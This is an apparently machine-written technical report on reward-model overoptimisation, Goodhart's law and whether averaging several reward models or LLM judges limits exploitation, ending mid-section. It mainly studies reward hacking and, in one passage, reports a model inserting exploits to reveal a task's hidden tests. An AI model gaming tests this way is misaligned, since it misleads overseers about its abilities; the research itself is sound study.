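# Combining several measures of value in AI objectives, and what their disagreement reveals

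## Proxies for value and what optimisation does to them

Developers train and select AI systems using scores. These would ideally measure what developers care about: how helpful an answer is, whether a program does its job, or whether advice is safe to follow. Nobody can compute these qualities directly, and having people carefully judge every output is too expensive, so developers use cheaper substitutes, such as a model that predicts human ratings, an automatic test, or a language model acting as a judge. Every substitute scores some outputs wrongly. A system optimised hard for high scores tends to produce outputs that the substitute overrates, and its scores then keep rising while its work gets worse. One remedy is to combine several substitutes, in the hope that they will not all fail on the same outputs and that their disagreements will reveal the failures. How well this works depends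 on what kinds of error the scores contain and whether they measure the same thing.

The *target* is what the designers want the system to achieve, and a *proxy* is any score that they use in its place. For an output y one can always write

proxy score(y) = quality(y) + error(y)

where quality means how well the output does on the target. The equation is true by definition. It is useful because the search has access only to the sum: an output can come out on top because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and the score alone cannot tell anyone which. Not every error matters, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest harmless case, a proxy that adds the same constant to every output's true reward. Such a proxy is badly calibrated, yet it ranks all outputs correctly, and picking its top scorer is as good as picking by the true reward. The damage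 comes from error that varies between outputs, most of all when it is large and positive on just those outputs that a search for high scores turns up.

### Learning a reward model from comparisons

Much of the research on this problem concerns one sort of proxy, the reward model, which is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training it is the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better. In one example, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and noted that such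 things change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Engineers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, the score, and adjust the parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

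Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so the data cannot fix a zero point. Adding 5 to every score does not change the fit. This does no harm with a single reward model, but the raw scores of two reward models mean little side by side until someone puts them on a common scale. The annotators' comparisons also constrain the scores only for the kinds of answers they saw, and the network extrapolates for other kinds.

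### Two ways of optimising

Best-of-n samples n answers to a prompt from the language model, scores them with the proxy, and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model through many small updates that raise the probability of high-scoring answers, commonly using an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a set of probabilities over answers, and they call the starting model the *reference policy*.

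Both methods shift those probabilities, and the size of the shift serves as a measure of optimisation pressure. It is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and old probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An OpenAI post on the mathematics of best-of-n gives a simple case, in which a system samples until an answer lands in a chosen subset. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of that subset's old probability, so restricting a model to what used to be the best tenth of its answers gives a divergence of about 2.3 nats.

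The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 10 for n = 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the true divergence when every possible output is so improbable that the n samples hardly ever include duplicates, as is normal for long free text.

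Reinforcement learning can go much further from the reference policy, and developers usually hold it back with a KL penalty. They train for

average proxy score − λ × KL(new policy, reference policy)

The best policy under this objective is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(score/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A small λ therefore means strong optimisation. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near answers on which the reward model is still reliable, but it measures only distance from the reference policy, and the proxy can still overrate an answer close to that policy.

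### Goodhart's law, and where a second proxy could help

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here "target" means whatever people optimise, although elsewhere in this report it means what they really want. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the slogan combines. It analyses a single metric and notes only in a footnote that several metrics follow "similar dynamics". This report needs more detail, because how much a second proxy is likely to help differs considerably between mechanisms.

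*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. If the proxy equals the target plus random error, the top scorer is likely to have a positive error as well as a high true value. In the standard example, an auction from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an item is worth $10 to everybody, but each bidder estimates its value too high or too low, so the winner is probably somebody who overbid. A second proxy helps if its noise is independent of the first's, because an output would then need favourable errors on both to score well by chance. Some noise always remains, and the next section calculates how much.

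*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into conditions where the old relation between proxy and target no longer holds. For example, an anemometer may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings stop tracking wind damage in the storms that matter most. A second anemometer of the same make would not show that something is wrong, but one that works on a different principle and reaches its limits at different wind speeds could.

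In *causal* Goodhart, intervening on the system breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, pupils sit two tests whose scores correlate, and a teacher drills general test-taking skill. Both scores rise, though the pupils may know no more about the subject. The second test gives no protection against this, but a proxy that depends on knowledge in some other way, such as a piece of practical work, might.

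*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began farming cobras to collect it. Counting live snakes would have exposed the farmers, at least until they learned of the count. An extra proxy makes this kind of gaming harder, but an agent who knows every proxy can game them all at once. The protection therefore lasts only while at least one check is beyond the agent's control or harder to fool than to satisfy honestly.

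### The gold-reward-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising against a proxy affects the target, using an experimental design that later researchers have reused. Finding the point at which optimisation becomes harmful requires measuring the target at many levels of optimisation, which would take a great many human judgements, so they used a model in place of the humans. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the target. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and the team used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, using best-of-n and PPO, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores throughout.

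The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two short formulas fitted the gold score's gain over the starting policy:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it by running best-of-n up to n = 60,000, so the good fit includes data the formula was not chosen to match.

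Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping the run early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods, though it is a fair measure within one method.

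Why did the gold score fall? Noise is not enough to explain it. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points of gold score. With equal variances that is half a point. The return shrinks as the noise grows, but it never turns negative. Gao and colleagues therefore put the fall down mostly to extremal Goodhart. Their illustration is answer length: if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length well past the point where it stops helping. For anyone who hopes to be rescued by a second proxy this diagnosis is awkward. Averaging removes independent noise, and the worst of the damage seems to come from bad extrapolation, which two reward models with the same training data may well have in common.

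The gold model is itself only a model, and the experiment cannot measure how its labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also noted that reward models correlate substantially with one another, which could make the synthetic setting a poor guide to the real one.

These experiments used models that are now old, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted them, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026) the proxy was a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers. On medical questions the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. This rise and fall is common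 but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites theoretical work in which an imperfect proxy can also produce steady improvement or immediate decline, depending on how the proxy's error relates to what the search favours.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far more data postpones the peak. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards they proved that no policy can gain more than

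σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the gold rewards, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms in the brackets is smaller sets the limit. Once K has passed the logarithm of the relevant data, further optimisation has nothing left to draw on. They then repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form remains open, but either way growth is slow: a 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%. Collecting more comparisons for one reward model is an expensive road to robustness, which is part of the appeal of adding a different kind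 of proxy.

Current systems still exploit their scorers, in ways that Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR also estimated how long a task the model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when runs with such exploits counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes.

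### One value, several values, several people

"Several proxies" can describe three quite different situations, and the same arithmetic does not suit them all.

In the simplest case, all the proxies are meant to measure the same value. A developer might train five reward models on the same judgements of helpfulness, or use both a reward model and a language-model judge to score helpfulness. Researchers call such a set an ensemble. Each output has one right score, so if the scores are on a common scale and differ, at least one proxy is wrong. It therefore makes sense to average the scores or to treat a wide spread as a warning.

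Proxies for different values can disagree even when each is perfectly accurate. For example, a full answer to a request for detailed instructions on picking a lock may deserve a high score for helpfulness and a low one for harmlessness. Averaging these scores sets a trade-off between helpfulness and harm, which someone should choose deliberately, rather than cancelling any error.

Annotators can also want different things. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, and a single reward model cannot distinguish these properties. Suppose that 60% of annotators always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer B. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. It would give the same lead if every annotator wanted the same thing but judged carelessly, choosing A six times in ten. More labels will confirm A's lead in both cases. A is the better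 answer if the annotators were careless, but if they were divided, 40% of them will still get the answer they did not want.

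## Averaging several proxies

Institutions that cannot measure what they care about often measure it several times. Students sit several examinations, journals send a paper to several reviewers, and some policies need the approval of more than one body. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use these examples to argue for averaging several measures of one goal. Gaming one evaluator may be easy, but gaming all of them at once is harder. Applied to a system that searches for high scores, the argument has four premises:

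1. Every proxy overrates some outputs.
2. The proxies' errors are at least partly independent.
3. Few outputs therefore fool most of the proxies at once.
4. The optimiser cannot reach those few outputs cheaply.

Every proxy makes errors. If we assume a distribution for those errors, we can calculate how much partial independence between proxies helps, how rarely they all overrate the same output, and how much searching it takes to find such an output. But we have to measure real reward models to learn whether their errors are independent, and whether those errors follow the assumed distribution among the extreme outputs that a search selects.

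The argument also has a gap, because the combined score is itself a proxy. An optimiser can raise that score without exploiting errors in most of the individual proxies. When the scores are averaged, one very large error can raise the result as much as several moderate ones. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) treats the combined reward as a proxy in its definition, under which a combined reward is open to hacking if, for every policy that maximises it, some other policy has a lower combined reward but a higher true reward.

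### How much error is left

Suppose that J proxies score outputs on a common scale. Each proxy's error has mean zero and variance s², and the correlation between two proxies' errors, averaged over all pairs, is r. The variance of the summed errors then consists of J variances of s² each and J(J − 1) covariances that average rs². Taking the mean divides the sum by J, which divides its variance by J²:

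variance of the mean error = [Js² + J(J − 1)rs²] / J² = s²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

If J proxies each have error variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the error variance of their average is s²/J + (J − 1)rs²/J. This equals s²/J when the errors are independent and s² when they are perfectly correlated, in which case averaging gains nothing. For correlations in between, the first term shrinks as J grows while the second rises towards rs², so adding more proxies with the same correlation cannot bring the variance below rs².

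The same result can be expressed as a number of proxies:

effective number of proxies = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

When proxies have positively correlated errors, their average has the same error variance as the average of a smaller number of independent proxies. With a correlation of 0.5, four proxies are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, ten to 1.8, and a hundred to 1.98. As more proxies are added, this number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed this equivalence for information sources with dependent errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, long before reward models existed.

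Proxies may also differ in how noisy they are. If n independent errors have standard deviations ε₁, …, εₙ, their sum has variance ε₁² + … + εₙ², so the standard deviation of the mean error is

(1/n) √(ε₁² + … + εₙ²)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang print 1/√n where this formula has 1/n, which must be a slip. For n equally noisy proxies, their version gives ε, which would mean that averaging doesn't reduce the error, while the correct value is ε/√n. The correct formula also shows that a plain average can have a larger error than the better proxy alone. For example, averaging two proxies with independent errors of standard deviation 1 and 2 gives an error of standard deviation √5/2, about 1.12. Adding the second proxy helps only if its error variance is less than three times the first's.

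Averaging several proxies makes large overestimates rarer, but it helps less when their errors are correlated. If each proxy's error follows a standard normal distribution, a single proxy overrates an output by at least 2 points about once in 44 outputs. Four proxies with independent errors all do so on the same output only about once in 3.7 million. Their average is at least 2 points too high more often, about once in 32,000 outputs, because the individual errors don't all have to be that large. For example, errors of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average 2. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average is at least 2 points too high about once in 175 outputs.

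The optimisation pressure needed to produce only overrated outputs, measured as a KL divergence, is minus the logarithm of their frequency. Even an optimiser that could recognise these outputs would need 3.8 nats with one proxy, 5.2 with four correlated proxies, and 10.4 with four independent ones.

### Choosing the best of 32 candidates

A real optimiser has access only to scores, so it is more useful to do the calculation for the output it selects. Suppose a system draws 32 candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. Quality and each proxy's error are standard normal across candidates, and each error is independent of quality.

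Let v be the variance of the mean error. Quality has variance 1, so the average scores have variance 1 + v. The largest of 32 independent standard normal draws averages about 2.07, so the winning score averages 2.07 × √(1 + v). On average, a fraction 1/(1 + v) of that score is true quality, which comes to 2.07/√(1 + v). The rest is error, and it is the amount by which the score overstates the winner's quality.

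| Proxies | v | Effective number | Selected score | True quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Four, correlation 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 2.64 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.53 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| Four, independent | 0.25 | 4 | 2.31 | 1.85 | 0.46 |

(Overstatements are rounded after the subtraction.)

A perfect proxy would give a quality of 2.07, and relying on one noisy proxy lowers that by 0.61. Averaging four proxies recovers nearly two thirds of the loss if their errors are independent, and about a quarter if they are correlated. A developer who already has four proxies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 can gain at most 0.07 by adding more of the same kind, but would gain 0.23 by making the existing errors independent. Averaging also lowers the selected score while raising true quality, so anyone who watched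 only the score would conclude that averaging had made the system worse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a variant in which the developer picks one proxy at random for each evaluation. Maximising the expected score is then equivalent to maximising the average of all the proxies, but each output needs only one evaluation. This suits reinforcement learning because it accumulates many small updates. It does not help with a single best-of-32 choice, where each score still contains the full noise of one proxy and the expected quality is again 1.46.

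### A bound on what search can exploit

The example assumes exact normal distributions. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a result that needs less. If a system picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, then

average overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

The bound leaves out any constant that the proxies add to every answer to a given prompt, since it cannot change which candidate wins.

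The overstatement of the selected candidate is its mean error, which cannot exceed the largest mean error among all K candidates. For any positive number λ, exp(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λ × error) over all the candidates, because the sum includes that term. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, each term averages at most exp(λ²v/2), so the sum averages at most K times that. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. Choosing λ to minimize this bound gives √(2v log K). The argument does not require the candidates to be independent.

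For 32 candidates, the bound is 2.63 with one proxy, 2.08 with four correlated proxies and 1.32 with four independent ones. The overstatements in the table are much smaller, partly because the winner is usually not the candidate with the largest error, and partly because the bound exceeds even the average largest error, which is 2.07 for one proxy.

Increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 1,024 raises the bound by only 41%. The effective number of proxies also acts as an exponent on the number of candidates needed to reach a given bound. One proxy with 32 candidates has the same bound as four correlated proxies with 32^1.6 = 256 candidates, or four independent proxies with 32⁴, about a million. If the assumptions hold, exploiting independent proxies takes a very large search.

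The bound rests on two main assumptions. The first is that v limits the whole tail of the mean error. Substituting the variance for v can give a bound that is far too low, even if the variance is measured correctly, because variance only weakly limits extreme errors. The second is calibration, which means that the errors average zero over the candidates searched. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to adaptive search, in which each new candidate may depend on all earlier scores, but only if the next error still has mean zero and a light tail given the search history. This condition fails when the search finds a kind of candidate that the proxies overrate and proposes more of it. Afrin and Shihab therefore do not claim that their result covers a policy that is still being trained against its evaluators.

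They checked the mathematics by simulation, with 50,000 prompts for each of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates. The average overstatement never exceeded 0.557 of the bound, close to the ratio of 1.46 to 2.63 in the one-proxy example. Because they simulated normally distributed errors, the results confirm the algebra and the code but provide no evidence about real judges.

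A test on real scores was less encouraging. When scores lie within a known range, the assumption about tails can give way to an extra term in the bound, and the overstatement then exceeds

√(2v log(K/δ)) + (c/3) log(K/δ)

with probability at most δ, where c is the largest possible error. Afrin and Shihab estimated v from 80 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems. In all 855 combinations of judges, rules and search sizes that they tried, the guarantee was no tighter than the range of the scores, which made it useless. They point to the small sample and estimate that a precise value of v would take about 100,000 pairs. More data would not be enough, however. With their settings (c = 2 and δ = 0.025) and 32 candidates, the second term alone comes to 4.8, more than twice the largest possible error.

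### Rare, huge errors

Tails matter because averaging proxies can make extreme errors win more searches. Suppose that, in the 32-candidate example, each proxy independently adds a mistaken 50 points to one output in a thousand. With one proxy, 3% of searches include such an output, and it wins. With four proxies, any of them can make the mistake, and a single mistake still adds 12.5 points to an output's average, far more than the 2.3 that wins a search without such mistakes. A wildly overrated output now wins 12% of searches, nearly four times as many as with one proxy, and its quality is no better than that of a candidate picked at random. Average quality still rises from 1.42 to 1.63, because the ensemble chooses better in the remaining searches.

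Averaging enough proxies would eventually dilute an error of fixed size, but heavy-tailed errors have no fixed size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws, in which that probability is proportional to x^(−a), are the simplest case. When the sum of two such errors is very large, it is usually because one of them is very large, so the sum exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as a single error does.

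The same reasoning applies to an average. The mean of J independent errors exceeds a large x mostly when one error exceeds Jx, and any of the J proxies can supply it. For a power law the probability is therefore about

J × (Jx)^(−a) = J^(1−a) × x^(−a)

Averaging multiplies the probability of an extreme error by a constant but does not change the tail exponent. With an exponent of a = 3, averaging four proxies makes an extreme error 16 times rarer, however extreme the error. If the proxies have different exponents, the one with the heaviest tail accounts for nearly all of the most extreme averages. This is why El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that an average is as heavy-tailed as the heaviest-tailed proxy in it.

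Search finds much larger errors when the proxies' errors have heavy tails. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) shows that the typical largest of K draws from a power law with tail exponent a grows as K^(1/a). For a = 3, going from 32 candidates to 1,024 makes the largest error about 3.2 times as big, whereas the bound for light tails rises by 41%. If four independent proxies are averaged, the optimiser must search 512 candidates to find an error as large as it would find among 32 with a single proxy, compared with about a million under the light-tailed bound. Whether the optimiser can reach bad outputs with little search therefore depends mainly on the tail of the error distribution.

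El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied how selecting outputs by a proxy affects their quality when the proxy's errors are independent of quality. In one set of cases, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the errors are exponential, the borderline between light and heavy tails, stricter selection improves quality at first and then makes no difference. If the errors follow a power law, quality rises and then falls back to the average of unselected outputs. Quality cannot exceed 1, so a very high proxy score requires a very large error, and outputs with very large errors have roughly average quality. In this model, a proxy can therefore correlate closely with the goal and still be unsafe to optimise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate that, with a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% may already be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation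 of 0.99995. Kwa and colleagues proved a similar result for quality with no upper limit, provided that its tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's.

They also showed that a KL penalty need not help. If errors start at 1 and follow a power law with a = 3, a policy can behave like the reference policy except that one output in 10,000 has an error above 100,000. This raises the average proxy score by more than 10 points while average quality barely changes, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0024 nats. With the average of four independent proxies, the same gain requires only 0.0027 nats. They proved that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

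Best-of-n is less exposed because it can only return outputs that the reference policy samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the selected reward grows only as a power of log n for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones but not power laws.

### What robust estimators might add

El-Mhamdi and Hoang propose using estimators that statisticians have long had for limiting the effect of a few extreme values. The median is the simplest. In the example with mistakes of 50 points, the median of four proxies goes badly wrong only if at least two make the mistake on the same output, which happens in about one search in 5,000, compared with one in eight for the mean. When all errors are normal, using the median instead of the mean lowers expected quality only slightly, from 1.85 to about 1.82. A related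 method, the median of means, splits a larger set of proxies into groups, averages within each group and takes the median of the results. It keeps more of the mean's noise reduction than the median does, but it needs many proxies.

This kind of robustness depends on independence even more than averaging does, because it assumes that wild errors seldom coincide. A median also ignores a lone proxy that is right when the others are wrong. Another option is to cap each score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case, but they caution about using one when the goal itself is heavy-tailed. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, would score a large loss and a ruinous one the same.

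It is uncertain how much of this applies to current ensembles. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) list combining several proxies as future work in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a paragraph of suggestions about it but no theorem.

### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly did not find them. A small model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling 7B's scores on 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for inputs that Starling overrated. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have diverged from the base policy by about 13 nats of KL divergence and gained only about 0.02 points. Both models are small by today's standards, and no search can cover every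 sequence. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also treats tail shape as varying by prompt, and if it does, a pooled histogram could hide a few dangerous prompts.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality do not explain why the gold score fell in the gold-reward-model experiment. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fell because errors depend on quality. They give an example in which quality is standard normal and every proxy error averages zero at every level of quality. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 receive errors with a variance of 4, and all others receive exact scores. The very highest scores then go to middling outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0. It should be 1, because the best of the middling outputs need the smallest errors to reach a given score, but in either case harder search stops helping. Averaging five or more independent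 proxies of this kind fixes the problem, because the variance of the mean error for middling outputs falls below 1 and the top scores go to good outputs.

Other kinds of dependence do not yield to averaging. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied normal distributions in which quality and error are correlated. Each extra point of score then brings

[Var(quality) + Cov(quality, error)] / Var(score)

points of quality. They assume that quality varies more than error, which guarantees a positive result. Without that assumption the numerator can be negative, and selecting for the score then lowers quality even though every tail is light.

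For instance, suppose quality has variance 1, and each proxy's error has variance 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with quality. No developer would keep a proxy that behaved this way over ordinary outputs, but one could do so among the strange outputs that long optimisation reaches. If one such proxy is used to pick the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, the selected candidate has an average quality of −0.73. Now average four such proxies, whose errors are independent apart from their common link with quality. The average has the same covariance with quality as each proxy does, but less noise. The average quality of the selected candidate falls to −1.25, because selection now follows the proxies' shared bias towards bad outputs more accurately.

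## Shared errors between proxies

Averaging works well when the proxies' errors are independent and poorly when they are not, so it matters which case real proxies fall into. Other kinds of variety are easy to mistake for independence. Two proxies have different makers if separate teams or companies built them. They use different methods if, for instance, one runs a program's tests while the other reads its code. Their errors are statistically independent if knowing that one proxy is wrong about an output does not change the probability that the other is wrong too. In that case

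P(both wrong) = P(A is wrong) × P(B is wrong)

Having different teams build the proxies, or using different methods, may help prevent shared errors. Neither guarantees it, because separate teams can make the same mistake and different methods can leave out the same fact.

### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Estimates of its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.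 The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One from Virginia and one from California did so 325 times, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

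Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct on paper but unreliable at the task's limited numerical precision. More than one programmer forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a line, that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or that testing may catch individual slips and leave common misconceptions in place. If testing works that way, it makes errors rarer but more alike, and the same could happen to reward models that developers tune until each does well on a validation set.

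Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming might still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicted. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that versions fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical software needs, and that the case for assuming they do is too weak. N-version programming is attracting interest again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports, language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program.

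### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran a similar test on nine language models acting as judges. The models came from seven families (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek). The main task was language inference. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, each labelled by 100 people, and counted the majority label as correct. A smaller check used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt.

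To find out how independent judges would have performed, Kohli simulated a panel in which each judge voted independently but kept its own error rates for each label and each of three difficulty levels. Applying the formula from the section on averaging to the correlations between the judges' errors gives the effective number of votes.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
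|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never be wrong. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. If 51 in 1,000 outputs wrongly received high scores from every member of a reward ensemble, an optimiser that could identify those outputs would need a KL divergence of only 3.0 nats to produce nothing else. It would need at least 6.9 nats if there were one such output in 1,000 or fewer.

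Using judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. On MNLI, errors had an average correlation of 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all between judges from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the sampling barely changed the effective number of votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

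Kohli also tried better ways of combining the votes. One method weighted judges by their accuracy, and another, called Dawid–Skene, estimated each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. On every dataset, each closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that accounted for correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that the bottleneck is the judges, not the way their votes are combined. This is only partly right, because giving all the weight to the best judge is also a way of combining votes, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI. Finding the best judge requires items with known answers, but so does weighting by accuracy.

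Some of the shared error may be disagreement with the annotators' majority rather than a mistake. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which the annotators were most divided. But the judges were also far from independent on clear items. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the judges were worth 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. That comparison is biased in people's favor, because their own majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them make is not counted.

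All these figures describe fixed items, mostly language inference, and nobody was optimising outputs against the judges. A search for high scores would favour outputs that many judges overrate, and the correlation on such outputs could differ from the 0.39 that Kohli measured.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

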